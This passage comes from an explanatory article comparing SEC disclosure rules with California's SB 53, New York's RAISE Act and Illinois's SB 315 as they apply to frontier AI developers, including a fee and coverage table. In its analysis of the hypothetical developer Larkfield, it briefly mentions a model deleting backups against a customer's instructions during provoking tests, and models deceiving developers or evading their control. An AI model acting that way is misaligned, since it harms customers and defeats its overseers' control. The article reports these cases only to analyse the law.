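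Courts may not uphold these restrictions. Lawyers who spoke to Law360 expected challenges, and Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* adds that the company could face an unmanageable number of separate arbitrations. Whatever the courts decide, SpaceX must file the same reports as any other listed company, so its shareholders keep their right to information even where they have lost most of their power to act on it.

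### State laws that ignore the listing

Three states have passed laws requiring large developers to disclose safety information, whether or not they have public shareholders. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for covered developers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. These laws cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

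| Rule | Developers covered | Trigger | What the developer must disclose | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors (Item 105) | Listed | A material risk to investors | A description of the risk, to the public | Prospectus and annual report; material changes each quarter | SEC penalties; damages if misleading |
| Cybersecurity incidents (Form 8-K) | Listed | A material incident on the company's own systems | What happened and its likely impact, to the public | Four business days after the company judges it material | SEC penalties |
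| Rule 10b-5 | Any that sells securities | A misleading statement to investors | The facts needed to make the statement accurate | None | SEC penalties; damages |
| SB 53: publication | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Having a frontier model; releasing a new one | A safety framework and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, to the public | Framework reviewed yearly; summaries by the release | Up to $1 million per violation |
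| SB 53: incidents | All frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | A report to the state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | For large developers, up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar to SB 53 | A public safety framework; incident reports to the state | 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
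| SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other two | Similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit | Audits start in 2028 | Civil penalties |

The state laws cover harm to the public instead of losses to investors. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A one in 1,000 chance of a $20 trillion disaster was not material for Larkfield because its shareholders would bear so little of the damage. SB 53's definition includes damage no matter who bears it, but a court might still have to decide whether a one in 1,000 chance is high enough to count as a catastrophic risk.

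Larkfield's actual finding would probably fall outside SB 53 as well. Deleting backups against a customer's instructions is unlikely to kill 50 people. The finding isn't a critical safety incident either. That term covers deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Larkfield's finding fails that last condition because its testers designed the 1,000 jobs to provoke violations.

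Anthropic may not have had to report even the break-ins involving its models to California. They happened while SB 53 was in force and affected real companies, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and the models do not seem to have been deceiving Anthropic. SB 53 would require a report if a break-in at a hospital injured patients, whereas the SEC's four-day rule does not require companies to report damage to somebody else's systems.

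California's incident reports are also not public. The state exempts them from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary each year, beginning in 2027. Large developers must also send the state regular, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Confidentiality may make developers more willing to report, and officials can act on the reports. But researchers, customers and rival developers cannot learn from an incident that only a state office knows about, whereas anyone can read an SEC filing.

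The Illinois audits could go further than anything in the other laws. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), no other state had required yearly independent audits of large developers. A developer's lawyers decide what goes into its risk factors, but an auditor might find a problem that they would have left out. Whether the audits reveal more will depend largely on how much access the auditors get and how much of what they find is made public.

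The fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.00005% of Larkfield's value, while Alphabet paid $350 million to settle the lawsuit over Google+. SB 53 also gives investors and the public no right to sue over a missing report. A developer concerned only about the fine could treat it as a minor business expense, although few would want California's attorney general to publicly accuse them of hiding a catastrophic risk.

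For listed developers, securities law and SB 53 could work better together than separately. Under securities law alone, Larkfield's lawyers could protect it by deleting a sentence about safety. SB 53 partly removes that option by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework. It also forbids them from making false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework, which investors can read too. If Larkfield secretly ignored its framework, it would risk a fine of up to $1 million from California and, if its share price fell when the truth came out, a shareholder claim for billions.
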